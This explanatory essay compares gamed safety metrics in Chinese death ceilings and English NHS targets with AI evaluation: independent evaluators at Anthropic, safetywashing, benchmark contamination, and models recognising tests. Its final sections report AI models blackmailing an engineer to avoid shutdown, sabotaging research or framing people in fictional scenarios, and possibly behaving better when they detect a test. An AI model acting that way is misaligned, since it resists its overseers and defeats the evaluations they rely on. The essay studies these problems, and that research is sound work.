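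Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

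Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot study earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies pursue aims their developers did not intend, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

The payment problem from Gujarat is mostly absent at METR, which is funded by donations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment that ended in October, though it received free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. But the company still chooses the evaluator. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiner, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

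Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no real check because its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, it has too few staff, and it is socially too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The criticism of its size has some merit, since its autumn assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

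METR's findings, however, do not look like those of an evaluator protecting its access. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. In November, METR published a review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and many other unpublished data for that review.

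METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic both sets that threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, so a second opinion matters most when the evidence is unclear. This criticism is some evidence of METR's independence, but cannot show whether METR would have been harsher if it did not need Anthropic's permission to do another review.

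### Who can withhold the evidence

An evaluator's permission to publish its conclusions is worth less if the company can remove the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

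That reason is plausible, since a competitor would want details of how a company speeds up its research. In the earlier study of four companies, METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But an outsider cannot tell whether the removed material was a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

Two versions of one figure show how this can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public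 statement was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty and placed the speedup below two, which sounds safer.

Readers know about this difference because METR saw both versions. Anthropic had already shared edited and unedited drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's terms also let it disclose that the company had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Any evaluator should insist on that right, since such a disclosure reveals no company secrets and shows readers how much they are taking on trust. A regulator could go further and require the unedited report for itself, as the board in Gujarat received every audit.

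Backchecks would be harder to copy. Two laboratories can test the same wastewater and expect similar results. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree widely, and paying them for agreement might only teach them to guess each other's answers. A second team could still repeat the factual parts of an assessment, such as counting the incidents in the company's logs and the number its monitoring caught.

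A government could charge AI companies a levy, use it to pay evaluators, and assign them to companies at random. One practical obstacle would be finding enough qualified evaluators without ties to the companies. METR, for example, has already run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

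## Attaching rewards and penalties: death ceilings and response-time targets

Even when honest people measure safety, a regulator has to decide how rewards and penalties will depend on the results. It can base them only on whether the number meets a pass mark, or it can use a sliding scale, where every change in the number affects the reward or penalty.

### Pass marks and sliding scales

A pass mark can make a single case worth a great deal of money. In 2011–12, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that missed this mark in any week owed about $300 for every patient who had waited longer. If a hospital sees 2,000 emergency patients in a week, it owes nothing when 100 of them wait too long but $30,300 when 101 do. It could avoid that fine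 by moving one patient out a minute sooner, or by falsely recording that it had. If the fine applied from the first late patient, no single case would be worth more than $300.

A simple pass mark also gives people little reason to improve if they are far from meeting it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) adds that those who comfortably beat the mark can slip back towards it without penalty.

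How much one death matters to an official's career also changes during the year. Suppose she must keep accidental deaths to 1,300 and expects about that many. In January, preventing one death will affect whether she meets the target only if the total would otherwise have been exactly 1,301, which has a chance of about one in 90. On 31 December, with the count at 1,301, she can meet the target by leaving out one death. Most real safety work has to happen early, when each death matters little to her career, but she can wait to falsify the count until she knows how many deaths she needs to leave out.

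### A test for bunching

When people can adjust their results, the results tend to bunch just inside the pass mark, as they did among the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The table shows two invented sets of 120 reports, sorted by deaths as a percentage of the ceiling.

| | 94–96% | 96–98% | 98–100% | 100–102% | 102–104% | 104–106% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 21 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
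| Adjusted reports | 21 | 20 | 36 | 4 | 20 | 19 |

In the second row, 15 reports have moved from just above the ceiling to just below it. If chance alone placed the 40 reports nearest the ceiling, each would be about equally likely to land on either side, and the probability of 36 or more landing below would be about one in ten million.

The *density test*, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, is a more careful version of this comparison. It fits one line to the counts below the threshold and another to the counts above it, then checks whether the lines meet at the threshold. This allows for counts that rise or fall steadily across the whole range.

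A jump at the threshold is a reason to look for gaming, but it can have other causes. Inspectors of English ambulance services applied a similar test to response times, which were supposed to be under eight minutes. They used the number of responses that took seven to eight minutes to predict how many should have taken eight to nine. One service had spikes at every full minute, including eight, because its staff often entered times by hand and rounded them. The density test can also miss gaming. For example, it would find no jump if every province left out a third of its deaths, whatever its total.

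### China's death ceilings

In 2004, after a series of severe accidents, China's central government began setting yearly ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, one for the total and others for categories such as coal mining, railways, fires and road traffic. Provincial officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling, and the *People's Daily* published the figures. By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made local officials' promotions depend on staying within local ceilings.

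Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, applied the density test to total deaths and to seven categories. In all eight, the number of reports dropped sharply just above the ceiling. For total deaths, the drop was more than four times its standard error. The drop was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, where deaths are probably hardest to hide or reclassify.

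The timing also points to gaming. At the end of September, the running totals showed no clear break at three-quarters of the ceiling, except in coal mining. The break appeared in the last three months, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling. Fisman said in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association, that provincial leaders made sure to get 1,300 deaths and not 1,301.

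Deaths are hard to hide, but officials can reclassify them. In 2007 the newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported that a crash victim counted as a road death only if he died within seven days. After that, officials recorded a natural death. A province close to its ceiling therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. The extra care may have helped some of them recover, but for the others it only changed how their deaths were recorded. A longer window, such as 30 days, would make this harder.

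Fisman and Wang could not rule out real improvement, because they had no reliable data on actual deaths, industrial output or safety spending. A province near its ceiling in December might have closed its most dangerous mines until January. But it could hardly have controlled road deaths, which made up nearly 80 per cent of the total, precisely enough to finish just under the ceiling.

The jump is also a poor guide to how much of the 45 per cent was false. Cutting a province's count from 1,310 to 1,300 lowers it by less than 1 per cent. But the ceilings fell as reported deaths fell, so officials who hid a few more deaths each year could have built up a large gap between reported and actual deaths by 2012. The figures were already suspicious in 2005, when China's reported rate of workplace deaths almost matched that of the United States, a much richer country.

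The local promotion rules may have had some real effect. Provinces that adopted them became about 10 percentage points less likely to exceed a ceiling, compared with an average risk of 19 per cent without the rules. This result is statistically weak, and local and provincial officials may have become better at adjusting the figures together. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) gives slightly better evidence from listed companies. Firms whose executives had held high government posts had two to three times as many worker deaths per employee as other firms. The promotion rules were associated with lower death rates, mainly at these connected firms. This would fit with inspectors becoming less willing to do them favours. However, provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and firms can hide deaths too.

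### Why not report even fewer deaths?

If officials could change the count, they still had reasons to stop just below the ceiling. A suspiciously low number might attract an investigation. They also faced the *ratchet effect*, in which a good result this year leads to a harder target next year. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark about Soviet factory managers that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

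China's ceilings did work like a ratchet. Fisman and Wang estimated that if a province reported 10 per cent fewer deaths, its next ceiling would be about 6 per cent lower. An official with a very good year might therefore have wanted to add deaths to the count. If many had done so, large falls in reported deaths should have become rarer after 2004. Only one category, industry and commerce outside coal mining, had earlier data, and large falls there were as common as before. Fisman and Wang concluded that there was no evidence that officials had inflated the counts. The test could have missed some inflation, because the pressure to report fewer deaths would have made large falls more common.

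A regulator can avoid the ratchet by giving everyone the same fixed target, but then those who already meet it have no reason to improve. Bevan and Hood point out that fixing one of these problems tends to worsen the other.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

England's health service used targets just as forcefully, but researchers had better data to judge the results. From 2001 the government published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for hospitals, based mainly on a few key targets, and it added ambulance services in 2002. Chief executives risked losing their jobs over a zero-star rating, and six of the first 12 hospitals to get one lost their chief executives.

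The main target required ambulances to arrive within eight minutes for 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Bevan and Hood report that about a third of services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they classified this way ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50. Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time.

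Ambulances still seem to have become faster. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only 3 of 32 English services met the target in 2000–01, the year before ratings began, while 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Wales is a useful comparison because it had the same target but did not rate its service. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Lack of money does not easily explain the difference, because Wales spent more per person on ambulances than rural England did.

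Health inspectors estimated that altered times had raised a service's figure by at most 6 percentage points, while some services had improved by up to 20. That leaves a substantial real gain, but the estimate excludes calls that staff put in a more convenient category and clocks that they started late. Inspectors found firm evidence of recategorised calls at only one service, but a government audit in 2006 found that 6 of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

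A faster response is also only a means of saving lives. A Scottish study found that 6 per cent of people whose hearts had stopped survived if an ambulance reached them within 14 minutes, and estimated that a response within five to eight minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 per cent. Every minute matters to the patient, but the target measured only whether the ambulance arrived within eight, so arriving after five minutes earned no more credit than arriving after seven. Staff complained that arriving after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient survived. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also measuring how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved and this figure did not, someone should check whether the times were recorded accurately.

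### Waiting for an operation

The targets for planned operations allow the strongest comparison. England and Scotland followed the same health policy until 1999. England then cut the longest permitted wait in stages, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months at the end of 2005. Scotland also had a maximum wait, but until about 2003 it neither published each hospital's results nor punished managers for missing the target. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waiting times changed in the two countries.

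| Effect of the English targets, relative to Scotland | Change |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that only the slowest 10 per cent exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Wait that only the quickest 10 per cent beat | About 1 day longer |
| Planned admissions | 11 per cent higher |

Hospitals treated more people instead of just reordering the queue, and the study found no reduction in emergency care and no rise in death rates. It did find that hospitals gamed the target to some extent by removing patients from the waiting list or suspending them, which stopped their waiting time from being counted. On the measures available, the gaming did not seem to harm patients' health.

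But national averages can miss serious harm in one place. Bevan and Hood describe a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The harm came to light through staff incident reports, and would not have shown up in a national death rate or the hospital's waiting times.

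### Four hours in an emergency department

Hospitals also gamed the four-hour target for emergency departments. Bevan and Hood report that they brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the periods when the government measured waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by counting trolleys in hallways as beds.

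Patient surveys provided a held-out measure. In the official figures, the share of patients who spent less than four hours in the department rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to about 95 per cent in the spring of 2004. In inspectors' surveys, the share who reported spending less than four hours there rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. The periods do not match exactly, and patients may misjudge how long they waited. But the surveys suggest that waits did get shorter, by perhaps half as much as the official figures implied.

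Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital organisations in England. They found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. Later work suggests that this assessment was too generous. Gruber and colleagues analysed 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found that hospitals admitted some patients mainly to meet the four-hour target, then gave them little treatment on the wards. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where some of this research took place, reports in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) that the target raised admissions by about 12 per cent and costs by 5 per cent among the patients it affected.

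The same research found that the target saved lives. More than 10 per cent of all patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Gruber and colleagues had no data from before the target and no hospitals without one, so they used this bunching to estimate how long patients would have waited otherwise. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits that were too short or too long for the deadline to affect, and used it to predict the waits in between. The actual waits in that range were 21 minutes shorter on average than the curve predicted.

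They then compared death rates. This was harder because patients who wait longest are often sicker, so moving them to just before the deadline changes the death rate there even if their care is the same. The researchers adjusted for this by assuming that, among patients who would otherwise have waited equally long, staff did not pick the healthier or sicker ones to speed up. Patients' ages were consistent with this assumption. After the adjustment, 14 per cent fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days. The IFS estimated that there were about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, based on deaths within a year of the visit.

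That is a surprisingly large benefit for 21 minutes, and the estimate depends on the fitted curve and the assumption about staff. Some details support it. Deaths fell most among patients whose waits had shortened most, and among those with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where speed matters. They did not fall among patients with various cancers, for whom a few minutes should make no difference. Extra admissions did not seem to explain the fall. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of over five million English patients that also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, but could not prove that the delays caused the deaths.

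False records cannot explain most of the bunching. When people invent times, they tend to favour certain final digits. Gruber and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that staff had miscoded less than 1 per cent of waits. Most patients recorded as leaving just before four hours therefore probably did leave then, although the check would not detect patients held in ambulances outside.

### When is a gamed target better than none?

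People who accept that hospitals gamed the targets still disagree about whether the targets were worthwhile. In a *British Medical Journal* debate, Gubb's *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) argued that the targets had worsened deeper problems such as poor teamwork. Bevan, who had documented much of the gaming, countered that they had brought real improvements in care.

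Bevan's case is the stronger one for waiting times, because the fair comparison is with what would have happened without the target. Scotland and Wales had less reason to game their figures, and their patients waited longer. A gamed target can still be worth keeping if its real improvements outweigh the harm and expense of the gaming. The IFS estimated that the four-hour target cost between £20,000 and £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life, including the cost of the unnecessary admissions. That is roughly what the health service is normally willing to pay.

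To make this judgement, a regulator needs figures from a similar place without the target, or from before the target began. She also needs a held-out measure of the outcome, such as deaths among emergency patients, which English researchers could track through national death records. And she needs to monitor related work that the target doesn't cover, such as follow-up appointments, because harm there may not show up in the main figures. The density test is a cheap way to decide where to send an auditor, but it cannot show whether the target does more good than harm. China's death ceilings and England's four-hour target both produced bunching, but there is good evidence that people were safer only in England.

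The same data can help in choosing between a pass mark and a sliding scale. In 2020 an official review was considering replacing the four-hour target with several measures, including an average wait for all patients. An average would remove the sharp cutoff at four hours, but a hospital could improve it by sending people with sprained ankles home ten minutes sooner while a few very sick patients waited all night. The IFS also warned against setting faster times only for patients with certain diagnoses, since staff often do not know the diagnosis at first. A deadline for all patients would still protect someone whose stroke was initially mistaken for a headache.

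In China, an equivalent check would compare the reported deaths with hospital or burial records that no official's promotion depended on. Without one, the 45 per cent fall could be mostly real or mostly false. Fisman and Wang suggest that if the central government wanted to calm public anger about accidents, a falling number could have done so whether or not fewer people were dying.

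## Testing AI models: safety benchmark scores

An AI model's safety score can become a less accurate measure of its safety without anyone deciding to game it, whereas in China and England, officials and hospital staff gamed the metrics. Training that improves a model's answers on a test may leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

The safety benchmark HarmBench is a fixed set of test cases that includes 200 standard requests for help with something harmful. The model being tested answers each one, and a second model judges whether it complied. If the tested model complied 36 times, its compliance rate is 18 per cent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Other benchmarks test *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks themselves, for instance by running code or sending emails. An agent might discover a chance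 to blackmail an engineer at an invented company, and the score is the share of runs in which it attempts the blackmail.

Developers use such tests to decide whether to release a model, and business customers use them to choose between models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers run many of the published tests themselves, so the problem of who measures arises here too, but an independent evaluator who ran the same tests could get the same misleading score. Cotra writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

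### Scores that rise with general ability

Many safety benchmarks reward knowledge or reasoning. For example, a test of truthfulness may ask about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned more facts will give fewer false answers. Scores can therefore rise from one model generation to the next even if the developer does no work on safety. In 2024, researchers used the term *safetywashing* for presenting such gains as progress on safety, and proposed a way to detect it.

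They started with the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models:

Ability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*₁ is a model's score on the first test, in standard deviations from the average, and *w*₁ is that test's weight. One number can stand for many tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The researchers then checked how closely ability tracked the score on each safety benchmark.

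The table shows how this works for five invented models and two invented benchmarks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Rank on benchmark Y | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It is 0.9 for benchmark X and 0.3 for benchmark Y. Anyone who knew the models' general ability could have predicted most of the ranking on X without running it.

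Scores on about half of the real safety benchmarks in the 2024 study correlated highly with model ability, so a developer could expect to do better on those just by training a more capable model. As with carbon credits, the difficulty is working out what would have happened anyway. If other models of the same ability average 80 points on a benchmark and a new one scores 82, only two points could be due to the developer's safety work.

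A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer dangerous answers about medicines, its users are safer, whatever the reason. Part of the correlation could also arise because companies that can afford the most capable models can probably afford more safety work too. But a high correlation does rule out treating the whole rise in scores as evidence of that work. The rise is usually a side effect of making models more capable. A company is gaming the benchmarks when it picks out the ones that were going to improve anyway and advertises those.

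Greater ability can also make a model more dangerous. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 at almost everything, including designing weapons, which GPT-2 could not help with. A safety benchmark therefore has to measure how much harm a model could do, not just how well it performs.

### What safety benchmarks should measure

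Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only risks the designers already knew about, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. Just two looked for failures nobody had foreseen. For 79 per cent, the main or only result was the share of cases a model passed or failed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

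A pass rate also ignores how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for this:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 95.1 per cent of test requests for hateful content and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content, so it failed about three times as often on the second kind. But in a large collection of real conversations, sexual requests were also about 42 times as common. By the formula, the model would produce hateful content about 7 times in 100,000 requests and sexual content about 900 times. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

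Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to weigh severity as well as frequency. One useful answer to someone building a biological weapon could do more harm than all the sexual content combined. The shares also come from ordinary users, whereas a determined attacker may send the same rare request hundreds of times. An estimate of this kind is still closer to the outcome than a refusal rate is, because the designer has to state who will use the model and for what.

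### Filters that recognise the source

Public benchmarks spread across the web, where developers gather training text. A model may therefore have been trained on the questions, and perhaps the answers, before anyone tests it. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can happen without the developer knowing. Some benchmark designers keep their test cases private to prevent this.

Keeping new test cases secret does not help if they look too much like the old ones, as research on safety classifiers shows. These filters are meant to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones before a model acts on them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such filters on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Researchers usually test a filter on prompts set aside from the same datasets it was trained on. Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time, so that the filter was tested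 on prompts from a source it had never seen.

The results use *AUC*, the chance that the filter rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. In the main example, the AUC was 0.996 under the usual method and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The filter ranked the wrong prompt higher in about 9% of pairs on unseen datasets, compared with about 0.4% under the usual method. Across filters built on four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

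The filters seem to have learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from. In 11 of the 17 datasets that Fomin tested this way (after merging two), every prompt had the same label, so a filter could give the right answer just by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6 per cent of the time. The gap persisted among datasets with both labels, and several standard remedies failed to close it.

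Fomin works for a company that sells security for AI agents, so he has some interest in showing that detectors fall short. Leaving out a whole dataset may also be a harsher test than some filters will face in use. Still, the finding shows a weakness in how machine-learning researchers use the term "held-out", because a measurement is only a useful check if familiarity with the source of the data doesn't help. The official test prompts were new to the filters but came from familiar sources, and the filters did just as well on them (0.997) as under the usual method.

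### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also deliberately fit a model to a test. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic's researchers then tried to train this behaviour out of their own models.

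Most of the comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in that training data. The score was the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs.

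The researchers first tried what they call an obvious step, training on cases like the test. They had a Claude model invent tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI rejected the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent, although every training example showed the right behaviour.

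Better reasoning in the examples helped much more. The researchers told the model that wrote the responses, for example, to think carefully about its role and respect human decisions, and they removed this extra instruction before training. With the instruction, the responses tended to discuss why the unethical option was wrong instead of just ignoring it. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

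Anthropic also has an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test | Held-out audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% | Starting point |
| Test-like cases, right behaviour | About 30 million | 15% | Not reported separately |
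| Test-like cases, better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% | No reduction |
| Larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% | No reduction |
| Advice on ethical problems | 3 million | About 1% | Best result |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.) In the conversations in the last row, a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and the model explains what it would do and why. The AI is never in danger and has no tools to misuse. Yet a model trained on these conversations matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the material, and it did better on the audit than models trained on test-like cases.

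The improvement depended partly on the last step of preparing the advice, in which a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it, but say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

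They call test-like training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". A developer who sees a rate of 22 per cent knows something is wrong. After test-like training she sees 1 per cent, but the model may behave as badly as before in situations nobody tested. In that respect she would have been better off without the training, because she would still have the warning.

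Anthropic had already used this kind of training in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it is consistent with them.

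This can happen without bad faith, because training a model on its known failures is a natural response. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safety training. But the resulting model resembles a car tuned to the official emissions test. The better method also needed less training material, so a developer who knows about it saves little by training to the test, although finding the method took many experiments.

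The audit does not prove that a model is safe either. Anthropic ran an older version of it on its own models, and it covers a limited range of failures. It will probably also lose some of its value as a check if researchers use it to choose between training methods, because they will tend to pick methods that do well on it.

### Can models tell when they are taking a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Li and colleagues built EvalDetectBench to measure it. Most worked at LASR Labs, a research programme, and two were from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

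The collection contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether someone will act on the output or score it. The researchers choose each model's questions separately from a list of 20, because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. The share of answers that point to a test is used as the model's estimate of the probability that the transcript comes from one.

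Twelve models had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Given a random pair of transcripts, one from a test and one not, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would pick out the test about 89 per cent of the time. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They did not measure whether recognising a test changed any model's behaviour.

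Some of the apparent awareness may be sensitivity to style. All the models rated real conversations as more like real use when they were with Claude models than when they were with other models. Which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, though it should have made no difference.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 smaller models with published weights. On 500 conversations, 24 of the models did better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts whose format did not reveal their purpose, with some real requests written like exam questions and some test questions written like casual chat. The best AUC on these was 0.622, and one of the stronger models dropped from 0.676 to 0.508,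 close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Many of the models had apparently recognised the format of a test rather than its purpose.

A model's internal activity can also differ between tests and real conversations even when its answers don't mention a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple classifier reading this activity could separate the two with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models they studied. But on a test of honesty, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. An evaluator who searches transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" may therefore miss most cases. Heidari and colleagues mention one outside evaluator that declined to assess an advanced model because the model made such remarks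 too often for the results to be reliable.

### Do they behave better when they notice?

Recognising a test distorts the score only if it changes the model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues looked for such changes by adding a sentence to the 200 HarmBench requests and giving them to 35 models.

| What the added sentence told the model | Average compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 18.0% |
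| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The models complied about equally when they expected a grade and when they believed the situation was real, and less in both cases than when the request came with no comment. If they had behaved well only for graders, they should have complied less when they expected a grade. Describing the situation as hypothetical had little effect on most models but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one. An AI judge found 21 statistically significant effects among 140 combinations of model and wording, whereas a simple keyword search of the answers found only 1.

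In a second experiment, Nayan and colleagues changed one model's internal activity. Pushing it towards "this is real use" made the model safer by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "this is a test" made the model less safe by the same amount. The models that were best at spotting tests were also the least affected by the framing of a harmful request. The paper describes benchmark scores as optimistic estimates of real behaviour, but its results for these models do not show that.

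These were fairly small models, and telling a model about a grader is a crude substitute for the model recognising a test unprompted. Advanced models give more reason for concern. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said it suspected a test in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. They also cite several experiments in which changing a model's internal signal for test awareness changed how safely it behaved. It is therefore quite possible that the most capable models score better because they recognise tests, but nobody has a good general estimate of how much better.

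Safety tests could also overstate the danger a model poses in ordinary use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it realises that a simulation has no consequences. Kutasov and colleagues think something similar happened in a blackmail test, because Claude seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as an AI in such a story would. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

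### How far the comparison with Volkswagen goes

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead regulators much as Volkswagen's cars did. Repeating the test more carefully doesn't help, because the score still reflects only behaviour under conditions that the model or car can detect. A test that resembles ordinary use would help, as road tests did for cars.

But a model can learn to detect tests during ordinary training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. Heidari and colleagues examined two models at each stage of their development and found that both could already distinguish tests from real conversations after the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. The distinction became clearer once the developers trained the models to follow instructions. Nayan and colleagues found that this later training improved detection more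 than increasing the model's size did. A rule that depends on what the designer intended, like the English court's definition of a defeat device, would not cover behaviour that nobody designed.

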